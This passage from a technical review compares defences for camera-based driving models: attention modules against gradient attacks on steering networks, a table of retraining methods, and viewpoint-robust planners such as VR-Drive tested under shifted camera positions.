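Another option is to change the network's design. In *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism*, Nadella, Barua and colleagues (2022) added attention modules to ResNet steering networks. Each module learns a mask that strengthens useful features and weakens the rest. Sensitivity maps showed that the networks focused more on the road ahead, and the mean squared error on clean images fell by 6% to 7%.

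They also report that attention improved robustness by up to 56%, but the remaining errors are very large. Under projected gradient descent, an iterative attack, attention cut the mean squared error from 4.76 to 2.58 square radians. The root mean square error therefore fell from 125 to 92 degrees, compared with about 13 degrees on clean images. The strength of the attacks is hard to interpret, because allowing perturbations 300 times as large raised the mean squared error without attention only from 4.76 to 5.85. A mask that directs the network to the road may also help little when the attacker alters the road itself.

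### Coverage and cost

| Method | Where it reduced errors | Change in clean error | Extra work while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of retraining, Deng and colleagues | Mainly one weak attack | −13% to +10% (RMSE) | None |
| Mixed retraining, Chen and colleagues | Distance errors under attacks apparently made for the old network | Not measured | None |
| Harmful corruptions, Shen and colleagues | Colour changes, blur, noise, simulated weather | −4% to −43% (MAE) | A small extra branch |
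| AutoJoin, Villarreal and colleagues | The same corruptions and transferred attacks | −8% to −31% (MAE) | None |
| Attention, Nadella and colleagues | Gradient attacks, with large errors remaining | −6% to −7% (MSE) | About the same network size |

The clean-error figures for Shen and colleagues' method come from AutoJoin's tests on four data sets. Those tests did not include the larger Honda set, on which the method's clean score fell in Shen and colleagues' own tests.

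Training is a strong option against ordinary corruptions because it reduces errors without slowing the car and often improves accuracy on clean images too. Training against deliberate attacks seems to have larger drawbacks. AdvBN, which computes attacks during training, raised the error on clean SullyChen images by half, and Villarreal and colleagues tested it only against transferred attacks. Certified Geometric Training does protect against an informed attacker, but its steering guarantee covers only rotations of up to 2 degrees.

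### Training for a moved camera

Recent work on geometric changes deals mostly with planners that predict waypoints and with cameras mounted in a new position. *VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner to also reconstruct the scene in 3D, which provides views from random camera positions during training. The car's correct path stays the same in all of these views, so the planner learns to produce it from many viewpoints.

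In *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid generating extra views by giving an existing planner, World4Drive, features from a large network pretrained to estimate depth and 3D shape. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the planned and recorded paths.

| Planner | Original camera | Tilted by −10° | 0.7 m lower | 1 m forward |
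|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 0.64 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive with 3D features | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 6.61 |
| AD-MLP, which uses no camera | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

VR-Drive, which was trained on varied views, gave the most consistent results of the camera-based planners. Part of its advantage may come from training on computer-generated views, since the test images were also computer-generated. AD-MLP plans from the car's own motion and has the lowest error in every column, so a planner can do well on this measure without using the camera. AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.19%, however, compared with 0.06% to 0.14% for VR-Drive.

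The benchmark does not cover sideways shifts, turns to the left or right, or roll, which are the changes that matter most for steering. But the failure with the camera 1 metre forward is relevant to any defence that gives the model details of how the image was transformed. World4Drive takes the camera's position as an input, as well as images. When Hashimoto and colleagues kept the altered images but gave their extended version the old camera positions, its error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 metres. The error had therefore come mostly from position values that were correct but absent from the training data, rather than from the new images. A steering model that receives the size of each random shift as an input would likewise need training on the full range of shifts.
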